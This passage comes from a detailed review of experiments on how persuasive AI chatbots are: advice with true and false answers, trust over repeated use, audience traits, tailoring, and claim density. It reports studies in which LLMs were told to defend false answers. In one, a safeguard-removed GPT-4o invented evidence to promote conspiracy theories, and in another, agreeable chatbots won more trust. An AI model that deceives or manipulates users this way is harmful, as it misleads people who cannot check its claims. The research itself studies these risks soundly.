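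The advantage grew with people's confidence, from about 1 point for someone who was 50% confident to 17 points for someone who was 90% confident, according to the researchers' statistical model. It came mostly from people who were confident and right, who were hard to talk out of their answers. There were few of them, since participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

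The advantage of the truth also seems to require a conversation. Without feedback, true hints were no more persuasive than false ones (25% against 32%). In a conversation, people can ask questions that are hard to answer when defending a false position. The LLM abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 conversations about true ones. When the researchers excluded the conversations in which it gave up, the overall advantage was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053).

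In experiment 4, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the LLM. The difference between true and false answers was significant only for humans, but it was not significantly larger for humans than for the LLM, so the experiment does not show that LLMs are better than people at defending falsehoods. The true answer was also usually the one the LLM would have given if asked neutrally. The LLM's greater success with true answers may therefore reflect what it learned in training, and might disappear on subjects where it learned something false.

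### What people learned about the source

Hovland and Weiss relied on the reputations of Oppenheimer and Pravda. In these experiments, the advisor had no reputation, so participants could judge its credibility only from the conversations and the feedback.

Students without feedback could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, they accepted 81% of the true answers they had initially disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. In experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong advisor as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed both equally in the fifth conversation, so they could apparently reject a claim without becoming warier of the advisor that made it.

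Students learned from feedback that an advisor was unreliable, but not why. In experiment 1, they rated the likelihood that the always-wrong advisor had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and that it had been instructed to mislead them at 5.9. In source credibility terms, they could not tell a lack of expertise from a lack of trustworthiness. The difference matters because an advisor that is ignorant of physics may still give good advice on cooking, while a dishonest one may mislead people about both.

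The choice of the first four questions probably made bad advisors unusually hard to detect. The participant had confidently got two of them right and two wrong, so an always-right advisor and an always-wrong one would each agree with the participant twice and disagree twice. Outside the experiment, most people's confident beliefs are presumably right more than half of the time, so a bad advisor would contradict them more often than a good one would. According to Jones and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people can use this kind of agreement to judge human advisors without feedback.

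The evidence about what happens without feedback also comes entirely from students at one American university, because every adult in experiment 4 received feedback. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and in experiment 1 they lasted little more than a minute on average. The always-wrong advisor was an extreme case, since commercial chatbots give many correct answers and some wrong ones.

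### Use over days and weeks

Other researchers have followed people for longer, but without controlling whether the AI was right. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by about 0.15 standard deviations a day, and their willingness to take its advice rose slightly, by 0.08 a day. Both increased whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them.

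Trust can therefore grow without any evidence that the advice works, and this growth would not be visible in studies with only one session. Trust did not grow among the students in experiment 2, but relationship advice gives people less to dispute than a physics puzzle, and the relationship chatbot was not trying to change anyone's mind. Everyone in the trial used that chatbot daily, so there is no group with less exposure for comparison.

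Two studies do not fit this pattern. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2026) used a quiz with rewards for correct answers, and persuasion fell over successive rounds. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed users of an exercise-coaching chatbot. Their step counts rose, but their intention to follow its advice did not change significantly.

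Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, collected data better suited to studying persuasion over time. They had 770 Italians discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same LLM once a week for four weeks. Before each conversation, participants reported their trust in LLMs, and afterwards they reported how much their opinion had changed. Researchers can therefore test whether a rise in trust comes before a larger change of opinion. The sample may over-represent people who liked the conversations, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four.

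Repeated use could also matter because the effect of a single conversation fades, and a service that someone uses every day could renew the effect before it disappears. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In the much smaller experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), changes in moral judgements lasted up to two weeks.

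Long use of a mostly accurate AI might also make people worse at noticing when it is wrong. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real, with and without a chatbot's help, over a month. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small, and the items changed between phases, so harder items could explain some of the decline.

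### Political opinions

People can't be shown a correct answer to whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They can check some political claims, such as what a ban would cost, but the evidence usually comes late and from a source they may also distrust. In the advice experiments, by contrast, the researchers gave feedback immediately. On most political questions, people are therefore more like the students who got no feedback, and an AI could probably mislead them repeatedly without losing much influence.

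The effects would probably be smaller for political views. Jones and colleagues note that most persuasion studies find shifts of about 5 to 15 points, while confidence in their experiments moved by as much as 48. Their questions had right answers and little emotional weight, and the advisor in the fifth conversation always disagreed with the participant, which left more room for change. People whose political views are part of their identity have more reason to resist changing them.

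Without correct answers to go by, people may judge an AI by how it treats their views. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, including the plastics ban, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the standard version. But participants rated the more accurate version less trustworthy than the standard one, and less respectful and satisfying than any of the others.

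Which version participants discussed politics with did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions. This is weak evidence that trust doesn't matter, because each version had only about 50 users and none was instructed to persuade them. Two versions designed to agree with and flatter users also earned no more trust than the standard one, which already agreed with users often. A longer experiment could have one chatbot agree with people's politics for several weeks and another challenge them, then have both argue for the same new policy. If the agreeable chatbot persuaded more people, agreement would have had an effect similar to that of correct answers in the puzzle experiments.

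## Which people are moved, and how far their traits predict it

Most results so far are averages, but people who read the same message or talk to the same chatbot can react very differently. Researchers try to predict these differences from traits such as political party, age or knowledge of the issue. They also test whether an AI is more persuasive when it adapts its message to those traits.

### Debate research before LLMs

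Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested whether people with different personalities respond to different styles of argument. They gave 637 online workers a short personality test. The workers then stated their views on topics such as abortion and the death penalty, read a text, and stated their views again. The text was a balanced expert summary, a factual exchange from an internet forum, or an emotional one from the same forum.

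The summaries changed people's answers by 0.50 to 0.62 points on average, and the forum exchanges by 0.27 to 0.39. People with extreme initial views moved 0.43 points, compared with 0.51 for everyone else. That gap is statistically significant but only about 0.09 standard deviations. No comparison group answered twice without reading a text, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between answers.

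Lukin and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict whether someone would move strongly towards "no", strongly towards "yes", or neither. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For emotional exchanges, the program was right 53% of the time without personality scores and 56% with them. The gain was larger on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, which rose from 0.44 to 0.56. The F1 gain was much smaller for factual exchanges (0.46 to 0.49) and balanced summaries (0.51 to 0.52).

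One study concludes that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, because adding personality scores improved a program's predictions. But better predictions don't establish this, since they would also have improved if agreeable people were less convinced. The program also had each person's initial view, which may explain much of its success without personality scores, because someone who starts at the "no" end of a scale has little room to move except towards "yes".

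Durmus and Cardie (2018) studied an online debating site and found that readers' prior beliefs often predicted the winning side better than the debaters' language did.

### Who moves most, and where AI has the largest lead

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much larger test, in which people discussed policies with either an AI or a human persuader. The researchers tested whether 14 of the participants' characteristics changed the AI's lead over the human persuaders. Even if none of them mattered, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about half the time. The researchers therefore corrected for multiple tests, and only two characteristics remained significant.

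The AI's lead varied with people's prior attitude and their knowledge of the issue. It was 8.7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. It was 7.0 points for people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 for people who knew more. When the researchers divided people into 49 subgroups, the AI had a significant lead in 45 of them.

These results show where AI does better than people, which is different from showing whom AI persuades most. Both invented cases below match the published leads for knowledge:

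| | Shift after talking to AI | Shift after talking to a person | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, less knowledge | 14.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Case 1, more knowledge | 14.0 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Case 2, less knowledge | 14.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Case 2, more knowledge | 9.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

In case 1, knowledge makes people no harder for the AI to persuade, but easier for a human to persuade. In case 2, it makes them harder for either to persuade.

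The other 12 characteristics may also affect how easily people change their minds. If women moved 3 points more than men regardless of who they talked to, the AI's lead would be the same for both, and this analysis would show no effect of gender.

### Room to move

Prior attitude is difficult to interpret because it also limits how far a person can move. Suppose a message moves everyone 15% of the way from their starting point to full agreement. On a 100-point scale, a person who starts at 30 moves 10.5 of the remaining 70 points, while a person who starts at 80 moves 3 of the remaining 20. The first person moves 3.5 times as far, even though both react to the message in the same way.

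This can make unrelated traits look important. If graduates start at 40 on average and everyone else at 60, graduates will move 9 points and the others 6. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a 3-point education effect, even though the difference comes entirely from where the groups started. The same can happen with party, age or any other trait correlated with prior attitude.

The statistical model must let the message's effect vary with prior attitude, not just control for prior attitude. Under the 15% rule, a person who starts at *x* ends at 15 + 0.85*x*, so the effect is 15 − 0.15*x*. If the model omits this variation, education may appear to account for it. Dividing each person's shift by their remaining distance to the top of the scale also works in principle, but it is unreliable for people who start near the top. For someone at 95, a random increase of 5 points would count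 as complete persuasion.

A rule of this kind could fully explain why the AI's lead depended on prior attitude. If the 25th and 75th percentiles of prior attitude were, hypothetically, 30 and 70, and the lead were 12.4% of the distance left to 100, it would be 8.7 points at the 25th percentile and 3.7 at the 75th. The researchers also suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change.

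Some opponents switch sides rather than only softening their views. Among people who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Lukin and colleagues found that people with extreme views moved less, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the newer analysis. Their study grouped strong supporters with strong opponents, while the newer analysis compares people who agree with people who don't. Extreme views could make people somewhat harder to move even if opponents move further than supporters.

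In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK discussed a topic such as taxes on the rich with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was randomly assigned a side. People moved further towards the model's position when it disagreed with them than when it shared their view. Eder and colleagues doubt the main reason is that people who already agreed had less room to move, because only 3% of participants were at the end of the scale. But under the 15% rule, people move less as they get closer to the end, even if nobody has reached it.

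When people answer the same question twice, their answers drift randomly towards the middle, which would produce the same pattern. This drift looks like persuasion if the model argued against a person's first answer, and like resistance if it argued for that answer. The experiment had no control conversation to measure the drift.

### Knowledge and need for cognition

The 1.6-point difference between people who knew more and less about an issue is small compared with the AI's overall lead. Knowledge plausibly still matters, because someone who has already heard the main arguments learns less from an AI that supplies many facts, and may notice more of its mistakes. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were both confident and right were hard to talk out of their answers. But people who know more about a policy may also start with different attitudes, so part of the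 difference could reflect how far their attitudes could still shift.

Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thought) resisted persuasion best. The elaboration likelihood model implies that such people resist weak arguments but not strong ones, and the advisors in these experiments often defended false answers.

However, participants answered the questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion after their conversations. Someone who had just been told they had followed bad advice might describe themselves as less thoughtful. Giving the questionnaire a week earlier would rule this out.

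### Party, trust and belief in AI's neutrality

There is little evidence that one American party is much easier for AI to persuade than the other. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, ChatGPT changed minds in both parties. Republicans who had seen no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their side, but its arguments still persuaded some of them.

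The warning of political bias seemed to have a larger effect on Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not significant (p = 0.40). The effect also did not vary significantly with the strength of people's partisanship, their trust in AI or how much they said they knew about the topic. These results only concern who responds to a warning, so people who trust AI could still be much easier to persuade in general.

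Liu and colleagues offer more direct evidence on trust. They presented the same model as either American or Chinese and adjusted for participants' initial views and their trust in the model. In three of the four combinations of label and topic, participants who considered the model objective ended closer to its position. But they rated its objectivity after the debate, so being persuaded may have led them to rate it as more objective.

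Goel and colleagues (2025) studied whether an AI's persuasiveness depends on how neutral people believe LLMs to be. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that the study measured these beliefs rather than randomly assigning them. People who think AI is neutral may also use it more or be less interested in politics, and either could make them easier to persuade. The randomly assigned warning avoids this problem. It made ChatGPT less persuasive, so perceived bias can reduce persuasion.

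### Age, religion and collective narcissism

The age result in the policy-label experiment was weak and concerned the effect of an AI label, not the effect of the message itself. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that measured reactions to the messages, which were charity appeals. In each experiment, about 650 Americans read posts written by people and by an LLM, divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities, and rated how persuasive each post was. The table shows correlations across all posts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

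| Trait | Donation, experiment 1 | Donation, experiment 2 | Rating, experiment 1 | Rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| More conservative | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| More religious | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Age accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in donations (the square of 0.03), and religiosity for 3% to 4%. Even the religiosity result may have little to do with persuasion, because religious people might give more to charity whatever they read. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that could donate without first seeing an appeal.

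Collective narcissism is the belief that one's own group is exceptional and that others fail to recognise this. Liu and colleagues found that people with more of this trait changed their attitudes less, whether or not the AI was labelled "Chinese" (p = 0.028). They had expected Americans with this trait to be especially resistant to a "Chinese" AI, but they found no sign of that, and an equivalence test ruled out all but a small effect.

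Collective narcissism accounts for 1.2% of the variation in attitude change. The average change was 10.4 points. Someone one standard deviation above the average in collective narcissism would move about 8.4 points, and someone one standard deviation below it about 12.4. Liu and colleagues had not predicted this relationship, and it could easily fail to replicate. Even if the true effect were as large as the one they found, an identical experiment would detect it only about 60% of the time.

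### Why most studies are too small

A study large enough to show that a message works is usually far too small to show for whom it works best. Suppose half of *n* participants read a message and half don't, and final attitudes have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, or typical sampling error, of the message's estimated effect is 2σ/√*n*.

To find out whether the message works better on women than on men, the researcher must estimate its effect on each and subtract one from the other. With equal numbers of men and women, there are four groups of *n*/4 people, and the standard error doubles to 4σ/√*n*. If the difference between men and women is half as large as the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the researcher needs 16 times as many people to detect the difference as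 reliably as the average effect.

If a message moves people by 10 points on average and the standard deviation is 25, a study with about 200 participants has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the message moves women by 12.5 points and men by 7.5, detecting that 5-point difference would take about 3,100 participants. If only a tenth of participants have the trait being studied, detecting a difference of the same size takes about 44 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

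The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison found that party made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the parties respond alike. With 2,144 participants, the experiment estimated the strong warning's effect at 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.056. The difference in its effect between two equal groups of voters would have a standard error of about 0.11. If the true difference were 0.11, half the size of the overall effect, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it.

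Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. In the same example, a true difference of 0.11 would be significant only if chance made the estimate about twice as large. A published list of significant traits from small studies would therefore contain inflated effects as well as false positives.

The test of 14 characteristics is more informative here because it was large enough to detect a 1.6-point difference in the AI's lead. But its participants had chosen to take part in online conversations, many more than once, and people who would refuse may respond differently.

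### Susceptibility and tailoring

Knowing that a trait makes people easier to persuade can tell a campaign whom to contact, but not what to say to them. Take invented results for two messages, in points of attitude change:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 10 | 6 |
| Extroverts | 7 | 3 |

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose introverts are more susceptible than extroverts to both message A and message B, but A works better for everyone. Then there is no reason to tailor. Now suppose instead that introverts move 10 points with A and 6 with B, while extroverts move 3 with A and 7 with B. If the two groups are equally large, sending everyone the same message produces an average shift of 6.5 points, whichever message the campaign chooses. Sending each group the message that suits it produces an average shift of 8.5 points.

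Early evidence on whether tailoring messages to readers makes LLMs more persuasive was mixed. In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported that messages tailored to readers' personalities were more effective than generic ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no such benefit for political messages. The corrected results of Salvi and colleagues also leave it uncertain whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive in debates.

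### Donation appeals for the right and wrong person

Caffier and colleagues showed each participant generic posts, posts written for someone of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and posts written for someone with a contrasting profile. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for instance, would see some posts meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest, all within 280 characters. Participants did not know who had written a post or for whom.

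In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they raised slightly more:

| Experiment 2 | Personalised | Generic | Written for the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus donated, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Rating of LLM posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rating of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The gain of 2.6 percentage points was worth about a quarter of a cent per post. Participants had one bonus to divide between six posts, so the gain may have come from money they would otherwise have given to other charities. The result therefore shows that personalisation attracted a larger share of their money, but not necessarily that it made them more generous overall.

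The second experiment reused the LLM's posts but replaced the human writers. In the first experiment, students trained in behavioural science had written for all kinds of people. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and could win $10 for the most successful posts. Personalisation helped only in the second experiment, perhaps because these writers tailored their posts better. But Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of personalisation on human and LLM posts, so the result could also be due to chance.

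Participants rated the LLM's personalised posts no higher than its generic ones, but rated those meant for someone else 0.39 points lower. By that measure, an LLM would gain nothing from a correct profile and lose from an incorrect one. The donations in the second experiment instead suggest a small gain from a correct profile and almost no loss from an incorrect one. Real profiles are rarely wrong about everything, so ordinary mistakes may do less harm than either experiment suggests.

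### Chatbots that match a user's personality or opinions

Eder and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner instead of adapting its arguments to the user. They instructed GPT-5 to behave like an extrovert or an introvert, and measured how extroverted each participant was. According to the old idea that people are drawn to those who resemble them, introverts should have preferred the introverted chatbot.

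Instead, introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, and rated it as less competent. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may find it hard to keep a conversation going. But both versions moved opinions by almost the same amount on a five-point scale, 0.198 points for the extrovert and 0.200 for the introvert, and matching the user's personality made no significant difference. As with the Chinese label, changing how people saw the source had no detectable effect on their opinions.

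The experiment tested only one personality trait, in conversations of three to five minutes. It also does not show whether introverts and extroverts would respond to different arguments, because the researchers varied the chatbot's style and not its arguments.

Matching opinions had a much clearer effect on ratings. People found a chatbot that shared their view more trustworthy, competent and warm. They also rated it more persuasive, although it changed their opinions less than one that disagreed with them. Some of this difference in opinion change may be due to random variation and to people having less room to move towards a view they already held, but the ratings are still a poor guide to influence. A company that asked users which chatbot was most persuasive would tend to choose one that shared the users' views.

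## How far the content of the messages accounts for the results

Labels, beliefs about an opponent and personal traits have mostly changed persuasion by a few points on a 100-point scale, while the messages have often moved people by ten points or more. The rest of the effect may therefore come from the content of the messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, has the most detailed evidence on which part of that content matters. The team attributes the AI's advantage to its ability to fit more factual claims into a conversation than a person can.

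### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI models to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found this to be the most effective strategy.

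Most of the human persuaders were better prepared than the survey participants who debated GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. The "selected laypeople" were the top performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies by vote and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

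| Persuaders | Number | Attitude change compared with control | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The last column compares each group with the AI's average over three experiments. The debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points in their own experiment. The largest estimated effect for any individual in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

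Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had outperformed them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement of 1.0 point was not significant (interval from 0.5 worse to 2.5 better), and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

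The fourth experiment measured behaviour. The people being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

### What people knew about their partner

The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. They also didn't ask people to guess, because most took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. They only asked people to rate how human-like the partner seemed.

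Many people could probably tell anyway that their partner was an AI, because it sent about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. In the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, where the AI's messages were also much longer than people's, 94% of participants recognised the AI. The AI's lead therefore includes any effect of believing that the partner is a machine, and the experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of the text.

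People's belief that they are dealing with an AI is unlikely to explain most of the AI's lead. In the policy-label experiment, the effects of the AI and human labels differed by about one point, and Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between an "AI" and an "expert" in live chats. The belief could still contribute to the lead, since Tomaino found that people argue less with a machine.

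### An AI limited to human speed and length

In the second experiment, the researchers also slowed down some of the AI models and shortened their messages. These models took about 92 seconds to reply and wrote 55 words per message. They were no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 better). They were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI (interval from 2.8 to 5.5), although their conversations had almost as many turns.

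On a 100-point scale, persuadees also rated the limited AI about 11.8 points lower than the unrestricted AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned. They rated it 6.8 points lower on making them feel understood and 6.4 lower on enjoyment, but 7.5 points higher on seeming human.

The limits made the AI seem 7.5 points more human but 4.2 points less persuasive, so a human manner is probably not the reason for its lead. Seeming more human may even have made it less persuasive. If people contest a person's arguments more than a machine's, as Tomaino describes, an AI that seems more human will meet more resistance. This probably accounts for only part of the loss, because the change in perceived humanness was modest.

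Length and speed also changed together. Long messages give more reasons, but an instant reply may impress people or leave them less time to think of objections. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed one AI that sent 294 words after a 92-second wait and another that sent 55 words immediately.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used an automated system to extract the claims from each persuader's messages and check them by web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12. Coaching increased the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made about 3 per conversation before coaching and between 4 and 5 afterwards.

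The researchers then compared 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive. In a linear fit, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions (R² = 0.89), 89% among the human conditions alone and 90% among the AI conditions alone. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the share across all conditions was 75%.

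A separate analysis of individual conversations estimated how persuasive humans and AI would be if they made the same number of claims. Without the limited AI, the AI's lead almost disappeared, with people 0.9 points less persuasive (interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). With the limited AI included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI (interval from 0.1 less to 3.0 more).

The R² of 0.89 describes the averages of 13 groups. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the number of claims may still be a poor predictor of whether a particular person will change their mind. With only 13 groups, the estimate is also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.67 to 0.97 for all claims and from about 0.36 to 0.92 for accurate ones. The drop from 0.89 to 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that inaccurate claims helped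 persuade people.

The larger problem is that the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. The conditions with the most claims also had the longest messages and the fastest replies. When the researchers included both claims and words in one model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but speed and fluency remain possible explanations. In individual conversations, the participant also affects the number of claims. Someone who finds the subject interesting may stay for ten turns and read more claims, and might have been easier to persuade from the start.

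The number of claims alone also doesn't explain why the limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI made 12 claims, while the debaters made four or five. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the debaters should have trailed the limited AI by about 3.6 points, well outside the interval for the difference between them. Either a debater's claim was more persuasive than an AI's, or something else in the debaters' messages made up the difference.

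### Many claims as a cue

Even if additional claims do cause persuasion, better arguments may not be the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations, all of which fit the data. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one reason that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, for which the researchers cite a 1984 paper by Petty and Cacioppo. Someone who follows none of the 37 claims about a housing policy might still conclude that a side with so much evidence is probably right. In the elaboration likelihood model, that person is using a cue.

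Claim density therefore doesn't measure argument quality. An argument about a carbon tax that lists twelve irrelevant statistics has a higher claim density than one that makes a single decisive objection, but it is a worse argument.

Persuadees rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker, but these ratings don't solve the problem, since people may call an argument strong because it convinced them. The donation experiment gives a reason to suspect this. The researchers told the AI to use one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves. But persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven strategies in the questionnaire, including some it hadn't been told to use, such as leading people from small commitments to larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

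People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with persuadees' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Argument quality, in the sense of having true premises, therefore did not determine who changed their mind, but persuadees may still have judged whether the claims would support the conclusion if true.

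### Differences between prompts and models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier project with the same lead author, comes closer to assigning claims at random. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random, in each persuasive conversation. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction.

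The researchers randomised the instruction, so it must have caused the additional persuasion. But the number of claims may not be the reason, because a model that concentrates on evidence may also choose more relevant points or sound more expert. Across the instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval, from 0.05 to 0.99, includes almost any positive correlation. On average, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more attitude change.

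Another part of the project suggests that the choice of content matters as well as the amount. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one to send. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest must come from other features of the selected replies.

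The actual model made a difference too:

| Model | Attitude change compared with control |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size and differ mainly in their later training, but one was about 3 points more persuasive than the other. That is roughly three times the estimated difference between an AI label and a human label in the policy experiment. The gap comes from what the models wrote, because someone who knew only that they were talking to "GPT-4o" could not have told the versions apart. In the same project, giving models personal information about the person being persuaded added only 0.43 points.

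A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points. A conversation has room for more claims and also lets the model answer objections, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

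If people respond to good arguments, an AI should persuade them more easily of true claims than of false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An LLM then argued for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

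All the models in the table are versions of GPT-4o. The researchers allowed the first two to invent evidence and told the third to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
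| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. There was no control conversation, but people giving different answers when asked the same question again can't explain a gap of about 25 points between two groups that started in the same place. But debunking produced very large changes more often. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory.

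The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half. Part of the reduction occurred because the model did not always follow its instruction to argue for the theory. In 14.8% of these conversations, it did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

The number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed, averaging 12.6 with the standard model and 12.0 with the instruction, counting both directions. Persuasion fell without a matching fall in the number of claims, so it must also depend on what the claims assert. People may judge how strongly a claim would support the conclusion if it were true, but be unable to check whether it is. That would explain both this result and their failure to notice false claims. An invented confession by an official would then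 be more persuasive than a genuine coincidence. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the researchers recruited people separately for each version, and those who talked to the truthful version were about eleven years younger on average.

A conversation could also mislead people while making few false claims. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed and by 11.5 points with the standard model. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Checking each claim separately would miss this, which is another reason not to treat a count of accurate claims as a measure of argument quality.

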